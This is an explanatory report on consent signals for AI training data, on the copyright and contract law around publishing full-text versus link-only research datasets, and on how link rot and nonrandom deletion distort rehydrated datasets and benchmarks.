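*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply text for AI training. It found that robots.txt files fully restricted more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Most of these restrictions were about a year old. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

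Those figures are more than two years old and probably too low for 2026. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. This blocking is a technical barrier, whereas the audit counted requests not to crawl.

A researcher who obeys every restriction will get a skewed sample. News sites and large forums restrict crawlers more often than neglected blogs do, so the writing in a dataset built only from unrestricted pages is older and less carefully edited.

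### The shared signal against AI training

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour a single robots.txt signal for refusing AI training, drafted by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Previously, a site that wanted to refuse AI training but stay in search results had to list each company's crawler by name. In the new signal, the line that normally names a crawler gives AI training as the purpose instead, and the usual Disallow and Allow lines follow.

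KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) gives companies' start dates for a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. Microsoft begins on 1 February 2027 and Google sometime in 2027. OpenAI promises the signal in the coming months, and Anthropic has started work on it but hasn't given a date.

The signal concerns how companies use the content, so a crawler may still fetch the page. It doesn't affect data that companies have already collected. The draft says that a general rule telling all crawlers to stay away expresses no preference about training. This could cause confusion in the EU, where Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out, because a court might treat the general rule as a valid opt-out.

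Companies are also interpreting the signal differently. The draft leaves out "grounding", in which a chatbot looks up pages to answer a question, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply the signal to grounding in Gemini. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes its commitment as voluntary and limited to "foundational generative AI training".

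The draft has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. She expects the draft could still become the standard in practice, because the largest companies have adopted it.

An IETF working group has been preparing two other drafts for longer. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) would extend robots.txt to carry preferences about use. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines those preferences, and the shared signal's definition of AI training comes from this draft. The vocabulary is still a working document, and the group has not reached consensus on it.

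### Do the signals spare academic research?

Some research falls outside the signals, but only because of the type of model involved. Keller and Thomson define AI training as using content to adjust a generative model. They exclude models used only for classifying, ranking or scoring, even if those models could also generate text. The definition therefore doesn't cover the example team's classifier, or a general language model that the team fine-tunes only to sort posts. If the team publishes that language model's weights for others to generate text with, the exclusion may no longer apply.

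Neither the draft vocabulary nor the shared signal has a category for research. A linguist who trains a small generative model to study how it learns grammar faces the same refusal as OpenAI, while a company that trains a classifier to target advertisements faces no refusal. A site owner who objects to commercial AI but would welcome the linguist can't express that with the shared signal. The vocabulary allows extensions, so the working group could add a research category, but sites would then have to decide which claims of research to believe.

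The signal has limited legal consequences for the linguist. Keller and Thomson's draft states that preferences don't affect copyright exceptions and "are not a security mechanism". In the US, ignoring the signal shouldn't amount to circumvention if courts follow Stein, and a copyright owner's refusal doesn't rule out fair use. Article 3 protects her at a European university. If she has to rely on Article 4 instead, the signal could make her training unlawful.

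The bigger problem for academics is practical, because a site that starts blocking crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away will usually block a university's crawler along with the commercial ones, as YouTube did to the Massachusetts researchers. Robots.txt and many blocking systems let a site admit particular crawlers by name, so if a team gives its crawler an honest name and a contact address, the site can at least choose to let it in.

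## Why do researchers publish links and annotations instead of the posts?

Once the 100,000 posts are on the universities' servers, the team has to decide what to release. Many teams publish a link-only dataset, which contains each post's address and the annotators' labels but not the post itself. Publishing the posts would be legally riskier than copying them was, while publishing a list of links is fairly safe in both the US and the EU.

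The labels are worth having even without the posts, because labeling can take more work than any other part of a project. One scholar told Howard-Sukhil that two or three assistants, each working five to ten hours a week, needed two months to mark up one volume.

### Why publishing copies is riskier than making them

Uploading the posts engages a second right. The team has already reproduced them, and now it also makes them available to the public.

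In the EU, researchers would usually have no legal ground for publishing the posts, even if anyone can already read them on the forum, because the text and data mining exceptions allow copying but not publication. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a German pupil used a photograph from an open travel website in a presentation, which the school put on its own site. The CJEU held that the school needed the photographer's permission. Otherwise, people could have kept viewing the photograph on the school's site even after he had removed it from the travel site. Similarly, if researchers published a copy of a forum post, people could still read it after the poster deleted the original.

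A US team has some grounds to argue that publishing the posts is fair use, because posters rarely sell their posts and other researchers need the data to check the results. But the courts let HathiTrust and Google copy whole books partly because the public never received whole books. A public download gives everyone the complete post, and if somebody pasted a newspaper article into it, the download includes a free copy of something the publisher sells.

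### Full-text datasets that disappeared

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien uploaded one million posts from the social network Bluesky to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, where he worked as a machine learning librarian. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* reports that he took them down and apologised the next day. The dataset included the identities of the people who wrote the posts, and hundreds of people had complained that he had used their writing without asking.

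404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reports that soon after van Strien apologised, other people uploaded sets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some of them apparently to annoy the people who had complained. It also mentions an earlier research dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts, whose makers had anonymised it and explained how to ask for removal. A large collection of posts evidently doesn't always cause an outcry, but van Strien's critics cared more about consent than about copyright, so a good fair use argument would not have satisfied them.

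Copyright was central to the second case. Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a nonprofit website for fan fiction. The dataset *Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by nyuuzyou, offered the full text of about 12.6 million stories on Hugging Face, with their titles, authors and tags. Hugging Face disabled the dataset after a takedown notice under the DMCA, which protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove material that a copyright owner complains about.

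*Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on the fan-run wiki Fanlore, dates the takedown to April 2025. The uploader filed a counter-notice and put copies on a Chinese platform and a personal website hosted in Russia. The platform removed the copies within hours, but the website did not. One defender argued that AO3's parent organisation couldn't send takedown notices for stories it didn't own. That is a fair point if the writers hadn't authorised it to act for them, but any writer could have sent a notice for their own work.

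Many AO3 writers responded to the release by locking their stories so only registered users could read them. This made the site less open to other researchers, including those who would never have republished a story. The Organization for Transformative Works, AO3's parent body, concedes in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it can't remove AO3's content from existing datasets.

### What a link-only dataset contains

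In a link-only version of the example team's dataset, the record for one post might look like this:

```
{
  "post_id": "48213",
  "url": "forum.example/thread/3107/post/48213",
  "retrieved": "2026-03-14",
  "sha256": "5d0c94...b7e71a",
  "persuasive": "yes",
  "agreement": "2 of 3"
}
```

| Field | What it is for | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Finding the post if the forum changes its addresses, and matching it to other files | Nothing by itself, though it leads to the poster |
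| Address | Telling a program where to fetch the post | The thread's title or the poster's user name, if the forum puts them in its addresses |
| Retrieval date | Showing which version the annotators read | Nothing |
| Content hash | Checking that the text hasn't changed | A very short post, by guesswork |
| Label | Recording the annotators' judgement | The poster's words, if annotators quoted them |
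| Agreement | Showing how many annotators chose the label | Nothing |

A content hash is a fixed-length code that a program computes from a post's text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct a 300-word post from its hash, but someone could identify a short post by hashing a few million likely ones and looking for a match. This might expose a post such as "I agree with Anna" after its author has deleted it. Because that may harm the author's privacy, even though it matters very little for copyright, the team could leave out the hashes of very short posts.

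The label field is the most likely to leak protected text, because annotators may also mark the sentence that persuaded them. The team can publish the sentence's position instead of its text, such as "characters 112 to 187", which is useless without the post.

In *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, yrtsk published identifiers and descriptions for about 13 million stories, but not the stories themselves. Users can find each story by adding its identifier to a standard AO3 address. yrtsk maintains that the dataset contains no copyrighted creative works, which is probably true of nearly every field. The tags may be an exception, because AO3 lets writers type whatever they like there, and a long, witty tag could be original enough for copyright.

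### How a second team rehydrates the dataset

Suppose a lab in Toronto wants to test its own classifier on the example team's data. It would follow roughly these steps:

1. Download the table, along with the script that the first team used to clean the posts.
2. Check the forum's current terms and technical barriers, and find a legal ground for copying the posts.
3. Request each address at a moderate speed and save the page.
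4. Run the cleaning script to extract the text of the post.
5. Compute a hash of the text and compare it with the published one.
6. Attach the labels to the posts that match, and report how many were missing or had changed.

The cleaning script matters because an extra space would change the hash. If the lab cleaned the pages in its own way, almost every post would appear to have been edited.

Rehydrating posts from X usually means sending the post identifiers to the company's API. X's *Restricted use cases* recommends this because the recipient then gets the current version of each post. When someone deletes a post, it is also left out of future copies of the dataset, which benefits that person but makes results harder to replicate.

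### Is it legal to publish links?

#### In the EU

EU law treats some links as making a work available, so researchers can't assume that every link is lawful. In *Svensson* (2014), Swedish journalists sued a company that gave its customers links to articles on a newspaper's open website. The CJEU held that such a link makes the article available, but needs permission only if it reaches a "new public", meaning people the copyright owner didn't have in mind when putting the work online. The newspaper's website was open to everyone, so the links reached no new public. Links to an open forum are lawful for the same reason.

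Linking can still infringe copyright if the work was put online without permission. In *GS Media* (2016), a Dutch website had linked to leaked *Playboy* photographs on a file-hosting site. The court held that a person who links to unauthorised copies infringes if they know, or ought to know, that the copies are unauthorised. It presumes this knowledge if they link for profit.

A few of the example team's links will lead to threads where users pasted newspaper articles. The team isn't trying to make a profit, so a court wouldn't presume that it knew about the copied articles. But if a newspaper complains about a particular thread, the team does know, and it should delete the record. A startup that publishes the same table to promote its product would have to check the links beforehand, which is hardly practical for 100,000 links.

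In *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), the CJEU ruled on framing, which shows content from one website inside a page on another. It held that if a copyright owner uses effective technical measures against framing, anyone who gets around them needs permission. Prohibiting framing in the terms of use isn't enough. The ruling hardly affects a table of ordinary links, because a reader who follows one goes to the forum itself and is subject to any access restrictions there.

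Links to archived copies are riskier than links to the original posts. Researchers often add a link to an Internet Archive copy in case the original disappears. But *Svensson* suggests that a link may reach a new public if the owner has taken the work down and it remains available only on another site without permission. So if a poster has deleted her post, linking to a saved copy may need her permission, even though linking to the original didn't.

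The team should also limit the metadata it copies, such as thread titles, dates and categories. If the forum has an EU database right, a table of this metadata might re-utilise a substantial part of its database, even without any posts.

#### In the US

A plain link doesn't reproduce or distribute the post, so the US dispute is mostly about the right of display. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Server Test Survives in the Ninth Circuit at Least for Now* describes *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which Google's image search framed full-size photographs stored by other websites. The Ninth Circuit held that a website displays a picture only if it serves the picture from its own computers, a rule known as the server test. The same court applied the test to embedded Instagram posts in *Hunley v. Instagram, LLC* (2023).

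Other courts have become less willing to follow the server test. In April 2026, the Second Circuit declined to adopt it in a case about embedded social media videos, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Sidesteps Server Test in Embedded Video Copyright Ruling* (2026). Four months later, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, became the first federal appeals court to formally reject it, a decision that Reed Smith's *Fifth Circuit rejects “server test” for embedded content* calls a landmark. The Supreme Court had declined an opportunity to settle the disagreement in 2025.

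In the Fifth Circuit case, the news app NewsBreak showed live pages from a newspaper publisher, Emmerich, inside a frame in its own interface. 600 Camp's *Transmit, Not Serve* (2026) explains that the court moved the focus from where a work is stored to who transmits it.

yrtsk relies on the server test to defend the AO3 table, and that defence is now weaker in Texas than in California. But a link-only dataset doesn't really need the server test. A table of addresses shows nobody a post, wherever the post is stored, and the forum transmits the text when somebody visits. The team would have more to worry about if it built a web page that displayed each post in a frame beside its label, because that would be close to what NewsBreak did.

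#### Contributory liability after Cox v. Sony

Someone who doesn't infringe copyright can still be liable for helping others infringe it. This used to be a serious concern for anyone publishing an index. Napster's servers listed song files without storing them, but in 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the record companies were likely to win their case against it. In *Perfect 10*, the same court held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it. Under that rule, one letter from a newspaper could have made a dataset's publisher liable for what other people did with a link.

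The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that risk in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion because Cox kept many of those subscribers connected. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

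In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa says the majority seemingly rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which anyone who knew about infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. He objects that the Court ignored the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, but an internet provider can cut off a customer it knows is infringing.

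The objection is a good one, but it wouldn't hurt the example team much. A dataset resembles the video recorder because the team can't control how people use the table after downloading it. The table also has an obvious lawful use, since a university that rehydrates it for research can often rely on fair use. The team could still be liable if it encouraged infringement, for example by advertising the links as a way to get newspaper articles without paying.

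*Cox* didn't change vicarious liability, which applies to people who profit directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to supervise. A research team that gives its table away normally doesn't profit directly from infringement or have that control over it.

#### Who is responsible for the rehydrated copies?

People who rehydrate a dataset make the new copies, so they need their own legal basis. A US university would rely on fair use and a German one on the Article 3 exception. A company in Paris would rely on Article 4 and have to respect opt-outs. yrtsk tells users of the AO3 table that they are "solely responsible" for what they do with the stories, which is a fairly accurate description of the law, although a notice can't change the law.

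A company that rehydrates the table in 2028 has to check for opt-outs at that time, even if the forum had none when the first team scraped it. If the forum has since added a login, neither team's earlier access gives the company a right to bypass it.

A team that publishes only links and annotations is still responsible for the copies it made itself. A photographer sued LAION over its copy of a picture, although the table LAION published didn't include the picture. The US ban on supplying circumvention tools could also apply to a download script published with the table, if the script bypasses the forum's bot check.

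### How the practice developed

ImageNet, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2009, helped make this way of publishing familiar in machine learning. They used search engines to find pictures and paid people online to check what each showed, and the collection grew to about 14 million images. The project didn't own the pictures. It published a list of their web addresses and gave the image files to researchers who agreed to use them only for noncommercial research and education.

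On Twitter, the platform's rules mattered more than copyright. Twitter didn't let the organisers of a 2011 search-technology competition hand over tweets, so they gave participants the identifiers of about 16 million tweets and a tool for downloading them. Sharing identifiers then became routine. Walsh's *Introduction to Cultural Analytics & Python* describes how Deen Freelon, Charlton McIlwain and Meredith Clark handled tweets about #BlackLivesMatter. They linked to individual tweets only if these had at least 100 retweets and came from users who were verified or had at least 3,000 followers. They kept the rest of their data private for a year and then released a list of tweet identifiers.

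Google's AudioSet applied the idea to sound in 2017. It labels about two million ten-second clips from YouTube videos with descriptions such as "dog" or "violin". Each row gives the video's identifier, the clip's start and end times, and the labels. Google also released numerical features computed from the sound, so people could train a model without downloading any videos. LAION later published links to billions of images.

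Researchers still give copyright as the reason. Rebekah Tromble, who studies political information at George Washington University, told MediaWell that her team can work with articles it has collected from news sites but can't share them with outside researchers, so it shares links instead.

The datasets from 2025 and 2026 described here differ in what they publish. AO3's stories appeared on Hugging Face as full text and as a table of identifiers, but only the table stayed up there. Links don't work once the original publisher has removed the material. In November 2026, Safeguarding Research/Culture (2026) highlighted an archive of the website Jezebel. The archive's creator had noticed that articles were vanishing and was recovering them from old snapshots. For copyright reasons, the creator expects to keep the articles in a "dark archive", closed to the public, and publish only the analysis.

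### How many identifiers does X allow researchers to share?

Twitter once let academics share any number of tweet IDs for noncommercial research. In April 2026, official pages from X (formerly Twitter) contradicted each other on whether this was still allowed.

X's *Developer Policy* allows people who use its data to share up to 1.5 million post identifiers with any one organisation in 30 days without written permission. Academic researchers may share identifiers only for noncommercial research that X has approved in writing, or for peer review or validation of such research. The *Restricted use cases* page repeats the 1.5 million limit but allows academics doing noncommercial research to share any number of identifiers.

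The pages also set different limits on sharing full posts. The policy allows 500 per person per day and the other page allows 50,000, but both permit only manual methods, such as sending a spreadsheet. According to the second page, nobody should make the full posts public.

Because X makes the policy part of its contract, a cautious team would follow it and ask for written approval before releasing a list. A public download could still be a problem, because X requires recipients to accept its terms before they receive any content, and it counts the identification numbers as content. A team could meet this condition by having people accept the terms on a form before they download the list.

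All these limits come from a contract, X's terms. Copyright doesn't protect a post's ID number, so someone who never agreed to those terms would have a good argument that they can share it freely. In practice, though, rehydration normally requires X's API. Anyone who registers as a developer can use it, but NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* describes access as constrained by cost.

Researchers who get API access through the EU's Digital Services Act are exempt from these sharing rules and follow separate ones.

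### Options between links and full posts

A team has several options between publishing everything and publishing only links. These let other people see or analyse more of the data while keeping most of the text private.

| Option | What other researchers get | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short quotations | A few passages in the paper | Long or unnecessary quotations |
| Extracted features | Word counts or other numbers | Features detailed enough to rebuild the text |
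| Access on request | The full posts, under an agreement | Sharing is still publication if almost anyone can join |
| Secure environment | The use of the posts, but no copy | Results that contain the text |

Quoting posts is easier to justify in a paper than in a dataset. EU law allows countries to permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, and a US team can usually quote a few sentences as fair use. In both systems researchers need a reason for each quotation, so they can quote three posts to explain what "persuasive" meant to the annotators, but they can't release the first sentence of every post on the same grounds. Anyone can also find the poster by typing the quotation into a search engine. Walsh has therefore started asking people's permission to quote them. Another group she describes paraphrased Reddit posts about childbirth and deleted the data after publishing their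 article.

Extracted features are facts about a text. The HathiTrust Research Center publishes word counts for each page of more than 17 million volumes, including books still in copyright. A researcher can use them to trace when a word became common or to sort novels by genre, but can't read the novels. Word counts would be less useful to the example team, because much of what makes an argument persuasive depends on word order. For example, "the council ignored residents" and "residents ignored the council" have the same counts.

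The team could preserve more of the order by publishing every sequence of five words, but then anyone could reassemble the post by matching the overlaps. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, are less safe than they look. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell recovered 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. Those passages were only about two dozen words long, but many forum posts are that short.

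With access on request, other researchers get the posts themselves after signing an agreement that typically forbids commercial use and passing the data on. This helps with privacy and makes misuse less likely, but the agreement can't give researchers rights that belong to the posters. Germany's section 60d allows such sharing only for joint research and quality checks. In the US, fair use is easier to argue when the posts go to a small group of vetted researchers than when anyone can download them, because the general public still doesn't have access.

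In a secure environment, researchers run their programs where the data is stored. HathiTrust, for example, provides a virtual computer on which a researcher installs software before switching to a secure mode. In that mode, the software can read the books but can't connect to the wider internet, and staff check the results before releasing them. A second team could test its classifier on the example posts in this way and get an accuracy score without holding a copy of the posts.

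This is legally the strongest of the four options, and it preserves posts that have since disappeared from the forum. But somebody has to maintain the system and check the results for years after the original grant has ended, and funders are sometimes reluctant to pay for a collection that the public can't open. Scholars told Howard-Sukhil that some grant-makers had not seen the point of digitising copyrighted books for HathiTrust, because the public couldn't open them. For 100,000 forum posts, a temporary account on the university's own server for the few people who need to check the work might be more realistic.

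## What is lost when a dataset contains only links?

A dataset published only as links shrinks over time. If the example team releases its addresses and labels in 2026, a lab that rehydrates them in 2031 can expect to recover between half and four-fifths of the 100,000 posts. The missing posts won't be a random sample, which can do more damage than the shrinkage.

### How quickly do links die?

The broadest measurement covers web pages in general. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2024) sampled about 91,000 pages from each year's Common Crawl between 2013 and 2023 and checked in autumn 2023 whether they still existed. By then, 38% of the 2013 pages and 8% of the 2023 pages were gone. The researchers counted a page as gone only if the response left no real doubt, so a page that blocked their program or had completely new content counted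 as alive.

People who try to download the pages listed in a link-only dataset will usually lose some of them. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, tested their own link-only dataset, an index of 122 million documents from a project that has crawled German university websites since 2012. In August 2026 they sampled 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs, and estimated that their tool could still fetch 36% of the web pages in the index and 40% of the PDFs. For web pages, the share was 75% for the June 2025 crawl and 19% for the February 2013 crawl. Some of the pages that the tool couldn't fetch still exist, but robots.txt files now disallow crawlers from accessing them, so a researcher who respects those files loses these pages too.

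Most measurements of how many posts disappear come from Twitter and are now historical. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) reports that a competition shared the identifiers of 16 million tweets in 2011, and that 27% of those tweets were gone within six months. Zubiaga also collected 30 datasets, containing 147 million tweets about events such as elections and hurricanes, between 2012 and 2016 and looked the tweets up again in May 2016. Overall, 81.4% were still available, but some of the oldest datasets had lost about 30% in four years. Pew's researchers followed 4.8 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and 18% had disappeared by the middle of June.

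Image links stop working at broadly similar rates. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 98.3 million of the 128 million images linked in one version of CommonPool, a large collection of captioned images, could still be downloaded. But *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that only half of the 141 million documents in another dataset, OBELICS, were fully downloadable by June 2024. Each document can contain several images, and the researchers discarded any document with a missing image. The example team would have the same problem if its labels depended on both a post and the post it answers. If each post has an independent 80% chance of surviving, only 64% of the pairs survive.

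### How many of the 100,000 posts would remain?

If a fraction *r* of the remaining links stops working each year, *N* links shrink to *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* after *t* years. If a measured share *S* survives for *t* years, then *r* = 1 − *S*^(1/*t*). In the Pew study, 62% of the 2013 pages survived about ten years, so *r* is 1 − 0.62^(1/10), or 4.7%. At that rate, the team would have 100,000 × 0.953^5, or about 79,000, posts left after five years.

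| Source of the rate | Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from 2013 (Chapekis and colleagues) | 4.7% | 95,000 | 79,000 | 62,000 |
| Tweets, worst datasets after four years (Zubiaga) | 8.5% | 91,500 | 64,000 | 41,000 |
| German university pages from 2013 (Idahl and colleagues) | 11.5% | 88,500 | 54,000 | 29,000 |

A constant rate of loss is only an approximation, and it can be far off. In the German index, a quarter of the newest pages disappeared in about 14 months, or 22% a year. At that rate, about 4% of the oldest pages would have survived from February 2013 to 2026, but 19% did.

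The rate falls over time because the most fragile links fail first. Of the tweets that Pew followed, 10% disappeared within a week, but only 15% within a month. A post that has been online for three years when the team scrapes it is past the period of highest risk, so measurements of fresh tweets probably overstate the losses for an old forum. However, the formula also understates the risk, because links can fail all at once. If the forum closes or adds a login, the team loses all 100,000 on the same day.

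### Which posts disappear?

Controversial posts disappear much faster than ordinary ones. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, looked up tweets from 16 political science papers that had published tweet identifiers. In the ten datasets on ordinary subjects, an average of 78% of the tweets were still online in May 2023. In the six about hate speech, violence, disinformation or bots, the average was 36%. The average publication year was 2020 for both groups of papers, so age doesn't explain the difference.

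*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that 54% of the political TikTok posts in its sample stayed online, compared with 79% of the other posts. Some of the posts that disappeared had more than a million plays. Losses were smaller in *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025), which recovered 8,616 of 10,000 tweets by members of parliament in April 2023.

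#### A replication that failed

Küpfer also tried to repeat a published study using only the tweets that remained. Kim (2023) had studied violent political rhetoric on Twitter around the 2020 US election and published the identifiers of 215,923 violent tweets. By November 2022, Küpfer could retrieve 35,552 of them, or 16%. Twitter's account suspensions caused more than half of the losses.

Kim's data had tracked events offline, including the Capitol riot of January 2021, but the surviving tweets did not. Kim had also found that violent tweets targeted women in politics more than men, after allowing for party, office and number of followers. In the surviving tweets, that effect was close to zero, and the estimate for senators shrank to 11% of its original size.

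A smaller sample makes results less certain, but it shouldn't move them this far. To test whether the mix of tweets was responsible, Küpfer resampled the remaining tweets to match the original balance of parties and genders. The estimate for women then no longer differed significantly from Kim's, though it was much less precise. The article is inconsistent about which tweets were more likely to disappear. One passage says those mentioning women and a later one says those mentioning male Republicans, but either loss would leave a sample that doesn't represent the original.

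#### What this does to a benchmark

This uneven loss can also distort a classifier's score. Suppose the example team had also labelled 10,000 of its posts as abusive and 90,000 as not abusive, and the two groups survived at Küpfer's two rates. A later lab would recover 3,600 abusive posts and 70,200 others, so the abusive share would fall from 10% to about 5%. The accuracy of a useless model that labels every post "not abusive" would rise from 90% to about 95%.

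A real classifier might catch 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Of the posts it flags, 64% would be abusive in the original data but only 45% in the rehydrated data, even though the model is the same. This assumes that the surviving abusive posts are typical. Moderators probably remove the most blatant ones first, which would leave harder cases and lower that percentage further.

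Two labs that rehydrate the data in different years therefore can't compare their scores directly, and would have to test both models on the posts that both labs recovered. Some teams replace the dead links instead. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting exactly 100,000 images of disasters and other incidents from a link-only dataset by drawing another address whenever a download failed. This is reasonable for training data but poor for a benchmark, because the next team will end up with a different set of images.

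Zubiaga's 2017 findings were more reassuring, with the surviving tweets still worded much like the original datasets. This is compatible with Küpfer's result. Zubiaga's datasets followed public events, where thousands of people post much the same thing, so the surviving tweets repeat much of what was lost. His tests also compared word counts across whole datasets, which could easily miss a change in one small group of tweets, such as the threats. A dataset of arguments about parking would probably stay representative as tweets disappear, but one about immigration might not.

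### Addresses that work but lead to something else

A link can still work after the content behind it has changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares the images online in 2023 with saved original files from CC3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million links to captioned images. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the hash of the original file.

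Many of the other 1.8 million were probably the same picture in a new size or format, since either change produces a different hash. A lab that keeps only exact matches would discard these pictures, but one that ignores the hashes may pair a caption about a dog with an advertisement. Forum posts have the same problem, because fixing a typo and reversing an argument both change the hash, but only reversing the argument makes the label wrong.

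Someone who has the original text can measure how much a page or file has changed. Idahl and colleagues could reproduce the stored text exactly for 5% of their web pages, and about 9% still shared at least four-fifths of their five-word sequences with it. An outsider who has only a hash of the text can't measure this partial overlap. Even an unchanged file can fail the exact-match test, because the software that extracts text from PDFs is slightly unpredictable. It reproduced the stored text for only 36% of the files that were identical to the archived ones.

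The counts shown next to a post also change. In Zubiaga's older datasets, 43% of the tweets had a different retweet count when he looked them up again, and in the newest ones 77% did. If the example team uses upvotes as a sign of persuasiveness, it should publish the counts it recorded, because nobody will be able to collect them later.

### Who can afford to rehydrate?

Downloading posts again from an open forum mostly takes time, but some platforms charge for it. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that Twitter's basic paid tier offered 15,000 tweets a month for $200, though for years anyone had been able to collect up to two million a month for free. At that price, downloading 100,000 posts again would have taken seven months and cost $1,400. Küpfer gives a price of $5,000 a month and considers it out of reach for most researchers.

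An AI company can easily pay that. A team that publishes only identifiers to stop companies from exploiting people's posts may therefore produce a dataset that companies can use and most universities can't. Sharing only links to news articles causes a similar problem. Rebekah Tromble told MediaWell that researchers who receive her team's links have to scrape the articles again or use expensive databases such as LexisNexis, which not everyone can access.

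Money doesn't help if the platform blocks the download. After YouTube blocked their university's computers, McGrady and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the error message their download tool gives when YouTube blocks a user, and found hundreds of reports.

Link-only datasets also burden the websites that host the content, because every team requests the same files again. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues registered expired web domains that had once hosted images from the datasets and logged the requests. They counted at least 29 complete downloads of CC3M a month. At 3.3 million links each, that is about 96 million requests a month for one fairly small dataset. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) argues that link-only datasets push these bandwidth costs onto the original hosts, which are often public institutions. Repeated downloads also give websites another reason to block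 crawlers, which makes more links unusable.

### Deletion as a way to withdraw

Some of this loss is desirable. Someone who deletes a post also removes it from every future copy of a link-only dataset, even if she doesn't know the dataset exists. If the team had published her words, she would have to find the dataset, ask for removal and hope that nobody had already copied it, as people copied the Bluesky posts and the AO3 stories. For someone who wrote about an illness, or who was fifteen at the time, being able to delete a post matters more than a stable benchmark.

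Deletion is a crude way to withdraw, though. It doesn't affect copies that researchers have already made unless they check whether the original is still online. Some platforms require these checks, and Küpfer reports that TikTok has tried to make researchers who use its API refresh their data at least every 15 days. Deletion can also leave information in the dataset itself. In CommonPool, the caption stays in the index after the image has gone, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that captions mentioning invoices, social security numbers or credit cards were slightly more likely than average to have dead links.

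A missing post also doesn't prove that its author wanted it gone. In 60% of the cases in Pew's sample, the whole account was no longer visible because its owner had closed it or made it private, or because Twitter had suspended it. About 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back. A link-only dataset therefore lets the platform, as well as the author, withdraw posts, including posts that show how badly the platform moderates. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) warns that a researcher who collects old tweets to study abuse may end up studying how well Twitter removes it.

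Research on deleted posts requires copies saved before the posts disappear. For *PoliTok-DE* (2025), researchers collected TikTok posts about a German election every day, saved the videos, and later checked which posts were gone. With only a list of identifiers, they could have counted the missing posts but not watched them.

It also matters who wrote the post. According to Zubiaga, Twitter had several public archives of deleted tweets shut down but let one, Politwoops, continue, provided that it kept only politicians' tweets. This line seems roughly right, because voters have a reason to see a promise that a minister has deleted, while nobody has a comparable claim to a private person's regretted post.

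*SURGE* (2026), a dataset of social media posts about events, tries to respect deletions while still allowing comparisons. Its maintainers remove deleted posts from each new version and ask researchers to cite the version they used. Later readers can then at least tell which posts a score refers to, though they can't recover the missing text from the version number.

### Can researchers keep the evidence without publishing it?

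The best remedy is usually for the team to keep a sealed copy and show it only to people who need to check the results. Someone who deletes a post mainly wants the public to stop reading it, and letting a few reviewers read it under an agreement is much less intrusive. If an author asks the team to erase her post from the sealed copy too, the team can do so and note the removal. A few erasures will rarely change a result.

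Idahl and colleagues may give named researchers temporary access to their full text for noncommercial replication, but those researchers would not be allowed to share it. Access is not guaranteed because it depends on whoever holds the copy. Küpfer tried to get the original tweets from Kim and did not succeed. A library is more likely than a researcher to still answer such requests in ten years. The German National Library has archived German tweets and intends to let people use them within its own systems.

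EU law already lets research organisations keep their copies to verify results, but whether they can share them is less certain. In *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, a study for COMMUNIA, which campaigns on copyright policy, Drabczyk and Tarkowski name uncertainty about sharing datasets as one of the two biggest legal obstacles to open-source language models in Europe. According to Idahl and colleagues, Drabczyk and Tarkowski propose a statutory right to share research datasets for verification. Such a right would have let a researcher in Küpfer's position see the original data without it being made public.

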